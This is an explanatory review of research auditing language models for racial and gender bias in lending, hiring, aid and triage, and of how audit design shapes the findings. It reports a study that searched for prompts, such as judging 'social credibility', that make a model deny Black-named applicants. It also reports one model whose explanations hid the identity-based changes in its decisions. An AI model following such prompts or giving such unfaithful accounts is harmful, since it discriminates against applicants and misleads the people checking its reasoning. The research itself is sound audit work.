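Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, so Bowen and colleagues conclude that charging the extra 43 basis points probably would not maximise a lender's profit. The repayment evidence is imprecise, though. Black borrowers' estimated rate of late payment was 1.1 percentage points higher, with a margin of error running from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher. The sample also includes only approved loans, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have repaid. In any case, US law bars lenders from using race in these decisions, even if it would help predict who repays.

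### Universities and neighbourhoods

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five models that anyone can download, because banks may prefer to run models on their own computers to keep customers' data private. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants whose incomes, debts and credit scores resembled those of real applicants. In one version, the model received only the applicant's credit score and race. In another, it also received the income, loan amount and the two measures of risk.

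When given the fuller application, all five models charged Black applicants higher interest rates, by 5 to 32 basis points on average. Four of the five gaps were larger than the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study of real mortgages found after similar adjustments. The extra information sharply reduced the average gap for some models but raised it from 13 to 32 basis points for Llama 3.1 70B. When given only a credit score, Command R charged white applicants 97 basis points more than Black applicants.

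A model could also favor one group in approvals and another in interest rates. When Mistral's model was given only race and a low credit score, it was more likely to approve Black applicants than white applicants, but it quoted Black applicants higher rates.

Cook and Kazinnik then replaced the race label with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1 per cent of students are Black. The gaps in the fuller version shrank to between 1 and 16 basis points. Brigham Young is also a Mormon university, so religion or region could explain some of the difference.

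The newest of these audits, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026), varies the neighbourhood on each application. The researchers took 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a copy of each, changing the location to a mostly white area of the same metropolitan region with a similar income level, and gave both versions to four small open models.

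Three of the four denied the original versions more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 per cent of the originals and 34.0 per cent of the copies. These gaps are far larger than the one Bowen and colleagues found with city names, but the signal was much plainer because the model read the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage. The applications also lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood.

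The fourth model, from Mistral, denied both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. Among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it listed "Other" as a reason for 51.3 per cent of those from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7 per cent of the copies. An audit that compared only approvals would have missed this difference, which matters because an applicant can pay down debts or correct a mistake about income but can't do much about a reason as vague as "Other".

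### Telling the model to use no bias

Bowen and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, putting the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question while leaving the race label in the application. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared, and its interest-rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points.

The exact wording mattered. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the rate gap, partly by treating white applicants worse. Their approvals fell by about 4 points, while Black applicants' approvals rose by about 2. Rates rose by about 18 basis points for white applicants and 7.5 for Black applicants. The simpler wording had left white applicants' approvals unchanged and lowered rates for both groups.

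Agarwal and colleagues tried three similar instructions, which worked less reliably. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average denial gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to be fair and follow the law raised the gap for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 4.1 to 6.8 points. With that instruction, Qwen2.5 also gave fewer specific reasons for minority neighbourhoods and chose "Other" more often.

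The two audits differ in too many ways to show why the instruction worked in one and not the other. GPT-4 Turbo was a leading commercial model at the time, and the instruction came immediately before each question. Agarwal and colleagues used small models and put the instruction in a general message at the start, in a format that most of the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened its effect. A lender cannot assume that an instruction that worked for GPT-4 Turbo would work for its own model.

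Cook and Kazinnik object instead that an instruction may hide a bias without removing it, so they changed the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They gave the model pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white", measured how the internal states differed, and then added or subtracted some of that difference while the model processed an application. This reduced the gaps in interest rates by about a third on average, and by roughly 70 per cent in the best case. However, they chose the strength of the correction that worked best on the same applications they used to measure its effect, so the reduction might be smaller on new ones.

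### Even-handed answers and biased internal states

A model with a hidden bias might pass a name-swap audit and still be able to discriminate. Tripathy and Buckmann investigated this in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (May 2026). Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper does not represent the bank's views. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B pairs of invented mortgage applications, 1,500 in all, that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name.

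The model approved 27.27 per cent of the white-named applications and 27.13 per cent of the Black-named ones, a difference of two approvals. The answers differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B also treated the two groups about equally. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which reports a preregistered test by Vohra and Ravikiran, likewise found no significant name effects in lending. But Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap when it was given the minority share of a neighbourhood, so a model that passes an audit with names may still respond to other signals of race.

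Gemma processes text in 48 successive layers, each with its own internal state. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference between the states for Black-named and white-named applications. The difference grew until the second-to-last layer, then almost vanished in the final one.

To test whether this difference could affect a decision, the researchers took 32 white-named applications that the model had approved. They added the average difference to the model's internal states for these applications, pushing them towards its states for Black-named ones. In some of the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost every approval into a denial. Pushing Black-named applications the other way had little effect. In Qwen2.5, the method worked better on the Black-named applications, and in Llama it mostly made the output incoherent.

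The experiment is good evidence that Gemma carries information linked to race that can change a mortgage decision, but not that this information does so in ordinary use. The researchers multiplied the difference a name produces by 40, and at its natural strength that difference left the two groups' approval rates almost identical. Amplifying any difference enough might also disrupt a model, whatever the difference represents. The researchers checked for this by repeating the test with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But those differences were much smaller to begin with, so they were still smaller after being multiplied by the same number.

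A second experiment is closer to how a lender might use a model. Tripathy and Buckmann used another model to search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without affecting white ones, and tested the best on 500 new pairs. One instruction was to judge each applicant's "social credibility", including their name. Gemma then approved 37.6 per cent of applicants with white names and 10.0 per cent of those with Black names. Another instruction, which never mentioned names, was to look for applicants who fitted the profile of the institution's most stable past customers. With that one, Gemma approved 15.6 per cent of applicants with white names and 7.8 per cent of those with Black names.

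The search was designed to find instructions that produce a gap, so it does not show how often a lender would write one by accident. But a well-meaning manager could write "fits the profile of our best customers." Repeating the name swap with the new instructions would have caught the resulting gap, which an audit of the model under its original instructions would have missed.

### What lenders use language models for

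None of these audits examined a lender's actual system. Bowen and colleagues say they do not expect lenders to underwrite mortgages directly with off-the-shelf models, and Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that letting a language model make lending decisions is not standard practice. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict credit risk less well than established statistical models when the data are a table of numbers. Language models may be more useful for extracting information from text for a conventional credit model to use.

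Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure that 38 per cent of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, but that covers AI of all kinds, including software that sorts documents. Newer models may also behave differently from those audited. The models in the Bowen audit date from 2023 and 2024 and have long been superseded. The November 2026 audit is recent, but its models are small and mostly from 2024.

There is better evidence of language models helping loan officers with paperwork. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that mortgage firms have begun using assistants that answer questions about an applicant's bank statements and declared finances. The team, from Columbia University and the mortgage technology company Tidalwave, built a test from questions users had asked an assistant already in service. They tested seven models, all much newer than those in the Bowen audit, including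 GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In one experiment, researchers added a deposit to a bank statement, changed only the sender's name, and asked models which deposits could have come from abroad. The models flagged 15.7 per cent of the deposits from people with English names and 74.0 per cent of those from people with names in other languages. GPT-5.5, Gemini and DeepSeek never flagged an English name. The models flagged names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script most often, at 92.4 per cent, but the rate fell to 52.9 per cent when the same names were written in the Latin alphabet.

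The test used only ten names per language, and a name in a foreign script may be weak evidence that money came from abroad. The names also belonged to the people paying the applicant, not to the applicant. Still, an applicant whose relatives or employer have such names could face more questions about ordinary deposits, and perhaps a slower application, even if the model never recommends approval or denial. Toles and colleagues did not measure whether loan officers act on these flags.

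## How much of an audit's result comes from the way it was designed?

Two audits of similar models can produce different results because they used different tasks. An auditor chooses whether the model scores applicants one at a time or ranks them, whether it sees a name or a stated race, and how much information it gets about the employer or lender. Each of these choices has changed the size of the measured gap in at least one study, and sometimes its direction. But two researchers who tried in September 2026 to reproduce one such reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage found no gap between groups that remained after statistical correction.

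### Rating or ranking

The reversal comes from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), a study of charitable aid that gave fourteen models 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The names on the requests signalled four racial groups and two genders. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5 for priority, ranked several requests against each other, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

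The same models rated Asian claimants higher than white claimants but ranked them lower. In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places below white claimants, equivalent to losing one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, which could be chance, and Black claimants showed no clear gap.

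These gaps are small compared with the effect of the claimant's story. When the models divided the money, claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received an average of $469 more than those who had caused their own hardship, for instance by quitting a job.

Lukk argues that differences in format can explain why earlier audits disagree, but they can't explain all of the disagreement. Even among six audits on Lukk's list that all showed models only one candidate at a time, two found an advantage for women or minorities and four found a penalty.

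### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They used short invented profiles of twelve job candidates, twelve loan applicants and twelve emergency patients. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had written these profiles for *AgentFairBench* without any hint of race or gender. Vohra and Ravikiran put each profile under forty full names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked profiles in groups of four.

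A ranking of four identical profiles under four names is obviously a test of bias. To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran made the four profiles differ in quality and balanced the names across many rankings. The table shows a set of four rankings balanced in this way.

| Ranking | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, strongest | Black, second | Hispanic, third | Asian, weakest |
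| 2 | Black, third | White, weakest | Asian, strongest | Hispanic, second |
| 3 | Hispanic, weakest | Asian, third | White, second | Black, strongest |
| 4 | Asian, second | Hispanic, strongest | Black, weakest | White, third |

Across the rankings, each group appears once at each level of quality and once in each place in the list, so a model that ignored names would give all four groups the same average rank. No single ranking looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran also ran placebo rankings, in which all four names came from the same group, to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

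The researchers planned 36 tests, covering three fields, three tasks and four group comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men). About two would look significant by chance at the usual one-in-twenty threshold, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. None of the 36 remained significant. In the yes-or-no hiring task, for example, the models shortlisted 56 per cent of candidates, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points.

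Black-named candidates still scored slightly higher than white-named ones, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. Both differences were statistically significant before correction. They are in the same direction as those in Lukk's ratings and most of the recent hiring audits, but about half the size of Lukk's.

### How much can a null result rule out?

An audit may find no gap because there is none, or because it could not have detected one. Researchers can test for the second possibility by inserting a bias of known size, called a planted disparity, and checking whether the audit finds it. Morla and colleagues wrote a stand-in program that took 25 points out of 100 from every candidate with a Black woman's name, and their software detected the bias. This confirms that the software works, but is little evidence that it would detect a bias of one or two points.

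Vohra and Ravikiran planted smaller disparities in their triage rankings. They recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, they recovered 0.08 and 0.03, but the margins of error included zero. Lukk found a gap of 0.067 in rankings, so these results don't show that the test could reliably detect a bias of that size.

The stronger evidence comes from equivalence tests. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no gap, while an equivalence test checks whether they contradict the assumption that the gap is at least as large as a chosen margin. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings, from Lukk's results.

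Their original 150 disguised hiring rankings were too few to exclude a gap of 0.067, so they added 600 more. The combined estimate was that Black-named candidates ranked 0.008 places higher, with a standard error of 0.027. The test uses a 90 per cent interval, whose far end is:

0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052 places

This is below 0.067, so the test rules out a gap as large as Lukk's in either direction. The researchers disclose that they decided to add the rankings after seeing the first result, but they had set the margin before running the test. However, the bound applies to Black candidates, while the ranking penalty in Lukk's study affected Asian claimants.

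Hiring ratings passed narrowly, with a corresponding bound of 0.084 points against a margin of 0.090. The calculation leaves out the variation that might appear if someone repeated the whole experiment.

In lending and triage, the ratings also rule out a Black-white gap as large as Lukk's, but the rankings do not. The smallest ranking gap that the test had a good chance of detecting was 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage. If a model put Black patients one place lower in one of every ten triage lists, the penalty would be larger than Lukk's, but this test would probably miss it.

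The reversal may not have appeared because Vohra and Ravikiran let the models give equal ranks, while the earlier side-by-side audits asked for a strict order. Forcing a model to separate people it would rank equally may bring out preferences that otherwise have no effect. Or something about aid requests may produce the reversal. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's requests through the same five models, both gaps were in the same direction as in the original, but neither was statistically clear.

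### Candidate order and mistakes in the analysis

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in the disguised rankings. In standardised units, this advantage was about twice their largest difference between demographic groups (0.094 against 0.049), but the estimates are too imprecise to show which is really larger. An auditor can cancel out the effect by balancing the order, as they did, but an employer whose software always lists candidates alphabetically might favour groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet.

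The paper's title, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, overstates these results. Changing the format, rewording the instructions or having the model submit its decision through a software function did not change the conclusion about race.

When Vohra and Ravikiran compared scores for the same applications, one rewording of the instructions had an effect of only 0.01 points. The effect had first seemed larger because, under the new wording, Black-named candidates scored 0.32 points lower than white-named ones. But this part of the experiment used only some of the applications, and the Black names had been assigned by chance to weaker ones. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the white-named ones.

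Morla and colleagues caught a different mistake in an early draft of their own paper. They had measured the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores and compared it with the difference between two runs on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. However, six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, the expected spread is 2.53 standard deviations with six draws and 1.13 with two, so a model with no bias at all would give a ratio of about:

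2.53 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 2.25

Nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six things with two. The corrected analysis of four models found only small differences between groups, and only in hiring, where white men's names scored lowest.

### Does the model recognise the test?

In Lukk's study, most models divided the money equally when the requests differed only in name. When the requests also described different situations, equal division became rare, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognise an obvious bias test and answer more carefully, but equal shares are also the right answer when two people have the same need.

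Part of the increase may be noise. The $121 is the average size of the models' gaps, regardless of which group each gap favours, so random variation raises it instead of cancelling out. Models that weigh different stories produce a lot of random variation, which is absent when a model always divides the money equally.

As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran included some rankings of four profiles that had names from the same group and differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models gave all four candidates equal ranks every time, just as they did when the names signalled different races. Equal ranks therefore don't show that a model is hiding a racial preference, because it may treat any irrelevant detail the same way.

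They also showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what its purpose had been. When given a list of possible answers, the models described 70 per cent of the disguised rankings as tests of fairness. But they said the same of 74 per cent of the placebo rankings, which compared no groups, so the list probably suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89 per cent of the obvious tests as tests of bias, but only 2 per cent of the disguised ones. The disguise therefore seems to have worked, as far as a model's own account can show.

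### What a name signals

The lending audit by Bowen and colleagues found a much larger gap when it stated the applicant's race than when it gave only a name. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared such signals on a far larger scale in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal or salary advice, and signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement.

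In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, Black users did better than white users with at least one signal and worse with another. Names usually produced little or no gap. Three lists of names gave almost identical results, so using a second list would not have revealed how much the kind of signal mattered. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of signal on seven models and also concluded that the choice of signal can change findings about bias.

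A name may have little effect because the model doesn't connect it with a race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99 per cent of the time when they stated their race, but between 9 and 36 per cent of the time from their first names, depending on the list. The four models that Morla and colleagues tested identified the intended race of all thirty names, but those were full names, shown on their own with a direct question about race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check whether their models inferred race from the names, so some of the gaps they found may be small because the names signalled race weakly.

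Names also signal things other than race. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate their thirty names:

- **class:** 56 per cent of ratings put Black names at a lower social status, and none did so for white names
- **foreignness:** 95 per cent of ratings took Hispanic names to belong to someone born abroad, and none did so for the other names
- **familiarity:** Black names averaged 3.0 out of 5, and white and Hispanic names both averaged about 3.9

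The sample of ten volunteers recruited by the researchers is small and unrepresentative, but the pattern is plausible. If a model gives a Hispanic name a lower score, the cause may be ethnicity, presumed immigrant status or both. Choosing different names doesn't easily solve the problem. *Fairness Is Not Enough* summarises research which found that people read names popular with highly educated Black mothers as less distinctively Black. Researchers who choose the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to choose names that also suggest a lower class.

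Knowing what a model associates with a name isn't enough to predict how it will decide. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may link a surname to an elite university, but this doesn't show that its decisions are biased.

The number of names and profiles limits how far a result applies. Vohra and Ravikiran sent tens of thousands of requests, but all their hiring results rest on twelve candidates. More requests measure the models' treatment of those twelve more precisely, but don't show how the models would treat other candidates. The small number of candidates matters most for yes-or-no decisions, because a name can change the answer only for a candidate near the model's threshold, and few of the twelve may have been near it. Leaving out any one name or profile barely changed the results, so they don't depend on any single one, but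 this check can't show how the models would treat a different kind of application. The loan profiles contained especially little information. An underwriter who reviewed them for Morla and colleagues rated the sufficiency of their information 2.9 out of 5 on average.

### Adding a real employer

The instructions in that experiment told the models only to judge "an application under review", without naming an employer or describing the job. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such details can matter a great deal. They changed the names and pronouns on IT workers' résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which expressly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

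Karvonen and Marks found that the racial gap in four open models was about 2 percentage points or less when the prompt contained little else. They then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, a Mistral model's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, while GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Across all the versions with realistic details, the gaps favoured Black and female candidates and reached 12 points.

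In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's identity changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

The gap may have been larger in the realistic version partly because the added details made the models more selective. The Mistral model accepted 87 per cent of candidates in the simple version and 40 per cent in the realistic one, so a ceiling effect, like the one in the mortgage approvals, may have kept its gap small in the simple version. The praise for diversity on Meta's careers page might also have encouraged the models to favour Black and female candidates, but this is less likely because removing those passages made little difference.

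Selectivity alone can't explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found so little bias, since their models shortlisted only 56 per cent of candidates. They also used newer models and shorter profiles than Karvonen and Marks, and their prompts contained no company description. An employer's name alone may not be enough to produce a large gap. Gao and colleagues included one, with a job title and location, and most of the newer models they tested had racial gaps of about one point or less. The null result therefore doesn't show that Karvonen and Marks were wrong, or that newer models would still treat candidates equally if given a full company description.

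Karvonen and Marks also edited the open models' internal states to weaken the signals of race and gender, which brought the gaps below 2.5 points. They worked out the correction from a separate set of invented examples, so their test is harder than the similar one Cook and Kazinnik ran on lending.

### Changing the job advert

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) changed the job advert while keeping the candidates' qualifications the same. Six small open models, acting as recruiters, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate. Each prompt stated the candidate's race or gender. In the race experiment, one version of each advert welcomed applicants from under-represented backgrounds, and the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

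| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the second advert, the "cultural fit" version, as penalising non-white candidates, whose scores did fall further than white candidates' scores. But white candidates had the lowest average with both adverts. An auditor would find Black candidates 1.29 points ahead of white candidates with only the inclusive advert, and almost level with them with only the "cultural fit" advert.

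Gender followed a similar pattern. On average, men scored slightly higher than women for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive" (6.85 against 6.72), while women scored higher by a wider margin for those advertised with words such as "supportive" (7.53 against 7.11). The two kinds of advert also had different job titles, but most of the change in women's scores remained when the models were given only the descriptions.

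These results don't contradict the null result in hiring either. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions to the model rather than a job advert, and they used names and much larger models. The task was different too. When a model rates how strongly to recommend a job to someone, a low score might reflect a prediction that the person would feel unwelcome there rather than a low estimate of their ability.

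### When the model changes after the audit

Even a well-designed audit describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. Bowen and colleagues saw GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage gap grow within three months. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) followed models for thirteen months, but it tested start-up investing rather than hiring or lending. Its 248,400 requests had the models decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university.

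Only GPT-4.1, of the four models tested in the first round in September 2025, was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts under the same dated model name. Taken together, the nine measured effects had changed by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005), although no single effect had clearly changed once Facchini allowed for the small number of founder names. The advantage for graduates of elite universities, for example, shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Five weeks later it was 0.38, which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary variation between runs. The test can't show what the provider had changed, and the 2025 responses didn't include a record of which model produced them.

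Elite graduates and women had an advantage in every run of the start-up pitch that all the models saw, including the runs with newer models, but the advantage could take different forms. The older DeepSeek model funded elite graduates only 7 percentage points more often than others, but gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often, but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

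A model can also change without any action by the company using it. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the old name continued to work. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months, but each gave three months for its model in the study.

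## When does a gap in model scores become a gap in who is selected?

The number of people who lose a place because of a model's score gap depends on the size of the gap, how many applicants score close to the cut-off, and how many places there are. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, simulated selection with ten language models. The average score gap between groups was nearly useless for predicting the selection gap in résumé screening, although it predicted the selection gap well in essay grading.

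### The same score gap at different cut-offs

Suppose two groups of equal size apply for a job, and the model's scores for each group follow a bell curve. Group A's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher than group B's. About two-thirds of a group score within one standard deviation of its average, so the curves overlap heavily, and a random member of A outscores a random member of B only 56 per cent of the time. The employer takes the highest scorers, regardless of group. The last two columns use unrounded shares.

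| Share of all applicants selected (%) | Group A selected (%) | Group B selected (%) | Selection gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 91.7 | 88.3 | 3.5 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 8.0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

The scores are identical in every row, but an employer who selects half the applicants passes the four-fifths rule and one who selects a tenth fails it.

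In percentage points the gap is widest in the middle, because most people score near the average and a small shift there moves more of them across the line. For small score gaps:

selection gap ≈ score gap × height of the bell curve at the cut-off

The curve's height is 0.40 at the centre and 0.175 at the point that only a tenth of people exceed. Multiplying each by 0.2 gives the 8 points and 3.5 points in the table. Although the gap in points shrinks as places become scarcer, the impact ratio keeps falling, because group B loses a growing share of the places it would otherwise have had.

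Psychologists who design hiring tests worked this out long before language models. In *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009) give ratios of 0.84 and 0.69 for the same 0.2 difference. Their ratios are slightly lower because they fix the selection rate of the higher-scoring group, rather than of all applicants, at 50 or 10 per cent. Many language-model gaps are smaller than 0.2. The largest difference between groups that Vohra and Ravikiran measured in their disguised rankings was about 0.05 standard deviations, which would give a ratio of 0.92 when 10 per cent of applicants are selected.

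In a single round of hiring, chance can easily outweigh gaps of this size. Sackett and colleagues consider 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority group, competing for 30 places. With no score difference, the ratio of the minority selection rate to the majority rate would still fall below 0.80 about 24 per cent of the time. A score difference of 0.2 would raise that to 53 per cent. Hiring four minority applicants instead of five lowers the ratio from 0.80 to 0.62.

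### Two points at 60 per cent and at 6 per cent

A selection gap in percentage points also means little without the selection rates behind it. Compare two employers who each select group B two points less often than group A:

- 60 and 58 per cent selected: impact ratio 0.97
- 6 and 4 per cent selected: impact ratio 0.67

If 1,000 people from each group apply to each employer, group B loses 20 places at each. At group A's selection rate, group B would have had 600 places at the first employer and 60 at the second.

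Lenders often approve more applicants than they refuse, so a ratio of approval rates can make a large disparity look small. In the audit by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96 per cent of applicants labelled white and 87 per cent of those labelled Black. The ratio is 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the model denied about 13 per cent of the Black applicants and 4 per cent of the white ones, roughly three times the rate.

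### Testing the measures against simulated selection

Cyberey and colleagues used ten models with downloadable weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma, Starling, StableLM and TinyLlama families. For résumé screening, they used real job descriptions for a software engineer, an HR specialist, a financial analyst and a retail worker. GPT-3.5 wrote six résumés for each job, some strong and some weak, and the researchers added names signalling four racial groups and two genders. They asked each model whether the candidate was a good fit and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. In each of 1,800 rounds, they drew a pool of eight candidates, one for each combination of race and gender, and selected the highest scorers for between one and five places.

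The second task used real English essays about part-time jobs and smoking bans, some written by native speakers and the rest by students from ten Asian countries and territories. The models graded each essay from 1 to 5, and the researchers simulated 1,200 rounds of selection from pools of ten. Native speakers and learners write differently, so the gaps combine any bias with differences in the essays, unlike gaps from a test that changes only the writer's name.

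For each model, job and group, the researchers compared the group's average score and selection rate with those of white men. Ten models, four jobs and seven other groups gave 280 pairs of score and selection gaps for résumés. The correlation between the two gaps was 0.13, whereas it would be close to 1 if the score gap were a reliable guide to the selection gap.

The researchers tested three other measures. Earth mover's distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence compare the whole spread of two groups' scores, without regard to which group is ahead. Rank-biserial correlation uses only the order of the candidates. To calculate it, pair every member of group A with every member of group B, then subtract the share of pairs that B wins from the share that A wins. A result of 1 means A always wins, −1 means B always wins, and 0 means they win equally often. Take three candidates from each group:

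- group A scores 92, 90 and 40, an average of 74
- group B scores 88, 86 and 84, an average of 86

There are nine pairs. The 92 and the 90 each beat all three of B's scores, and the 40 loses to all three:

rank-biserial correlation = 6/9 − 3/9 = +0.33

B's average score is 12 points higher than A's, but if there are only one or two places, they all go to A. The score of 40 lowers A's average a lot, but A can lose at most one place because of it.

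The table shows how closely each measure tracked the simulated results. A dagger marks a correlation that was not significant at the 1 per cent level. "Qualified" refers to résumés written to be strong, or essays that human raters placed in the top half.

| Measure | Résumés, all candidates | Résumés, qualified only | Essays, all | Essays, qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13† | −0.02† | 0.89 | 0.70 |
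| Earth mover's distance | −0.09† | −0.06† | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19† |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The average probably did so much worse with résumés because of how the scores were distributed. Most résumé scores were high, with a few far below the rest, like group A's 40 in the example. The essay scores were spread more symmetrically. Cyberey and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it separately.

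The average correlated only weakly with the résumé selection gap, at between 0.13 and 0.19 for every quota from one to five places. When the researchers ranked the ten models from fairest to most biased, the usual measures often ranked models with larger selection gaps as fairer than models with smaller ones. Every measure except rank-biserial correlation also understated the harm to white women.

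Rank-biserial correlation predicts the selection gap partly by construction, however. If one member of group A and one member of group B compete for a single place, each group's selection rate is the share of pairs it wins, and the difference between the two rates equals the rank-biserial correlation. The link is weaker in pools of eight, but the researchers still calculated the measure and simulated the selections from the same models' scores. A correlation of 0.86 therefore doesn't show that the measure would predict a real employer's choices. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and most are small. A program filled the places, so the experiment doesn't test how recruiters respond to scores.

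The failure of the average is the more useful result. An auditor who has the individual scores but reports only their average discards the information that determines who is selected. Rank-biserial correlation keeps more of that information but still gives the same figure whatever the quota. In the small example, if there were five places instead of two, B would get three and A two. An auditor who knows the employer's quota can simulate the selection.

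Rankings can also change a lot when the rank-biserial correlation is near zero. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) tested how search models rank gender-swapped versions of the same text. One model's correlation in French was −0.03, almost perfectly balanced, yet its rankings shifted by 162 positions.

Such reshuffling matters most when there are few places. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took résumés that four search models had ranked in the top five for a job and changed the race or gender signalled by the name. On average, about 46 per cent dropped out of the top five. When the same test was run on the top 100, more than 12 per cent dropped out for every model. But a résumé already in the top five has far more room to fall than to rise, and replacing a name with another from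 the same group, adding typing errors or removing line breaks sometimes had as large an effect. Much of the change may therefore have little to do with race or gender.

### Do general bias tests predict anything?

Employers without model scores from their own applicants may rely on published bias tests to choose a model. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) checked whether such tests predict behaviour in more realistic tasks. One standard test measures whether a model connects "he" with a physician more readily than "she". The study applied the same three measures of gender bias to standard tests and to bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary software users and English-language exercises written by seven models.

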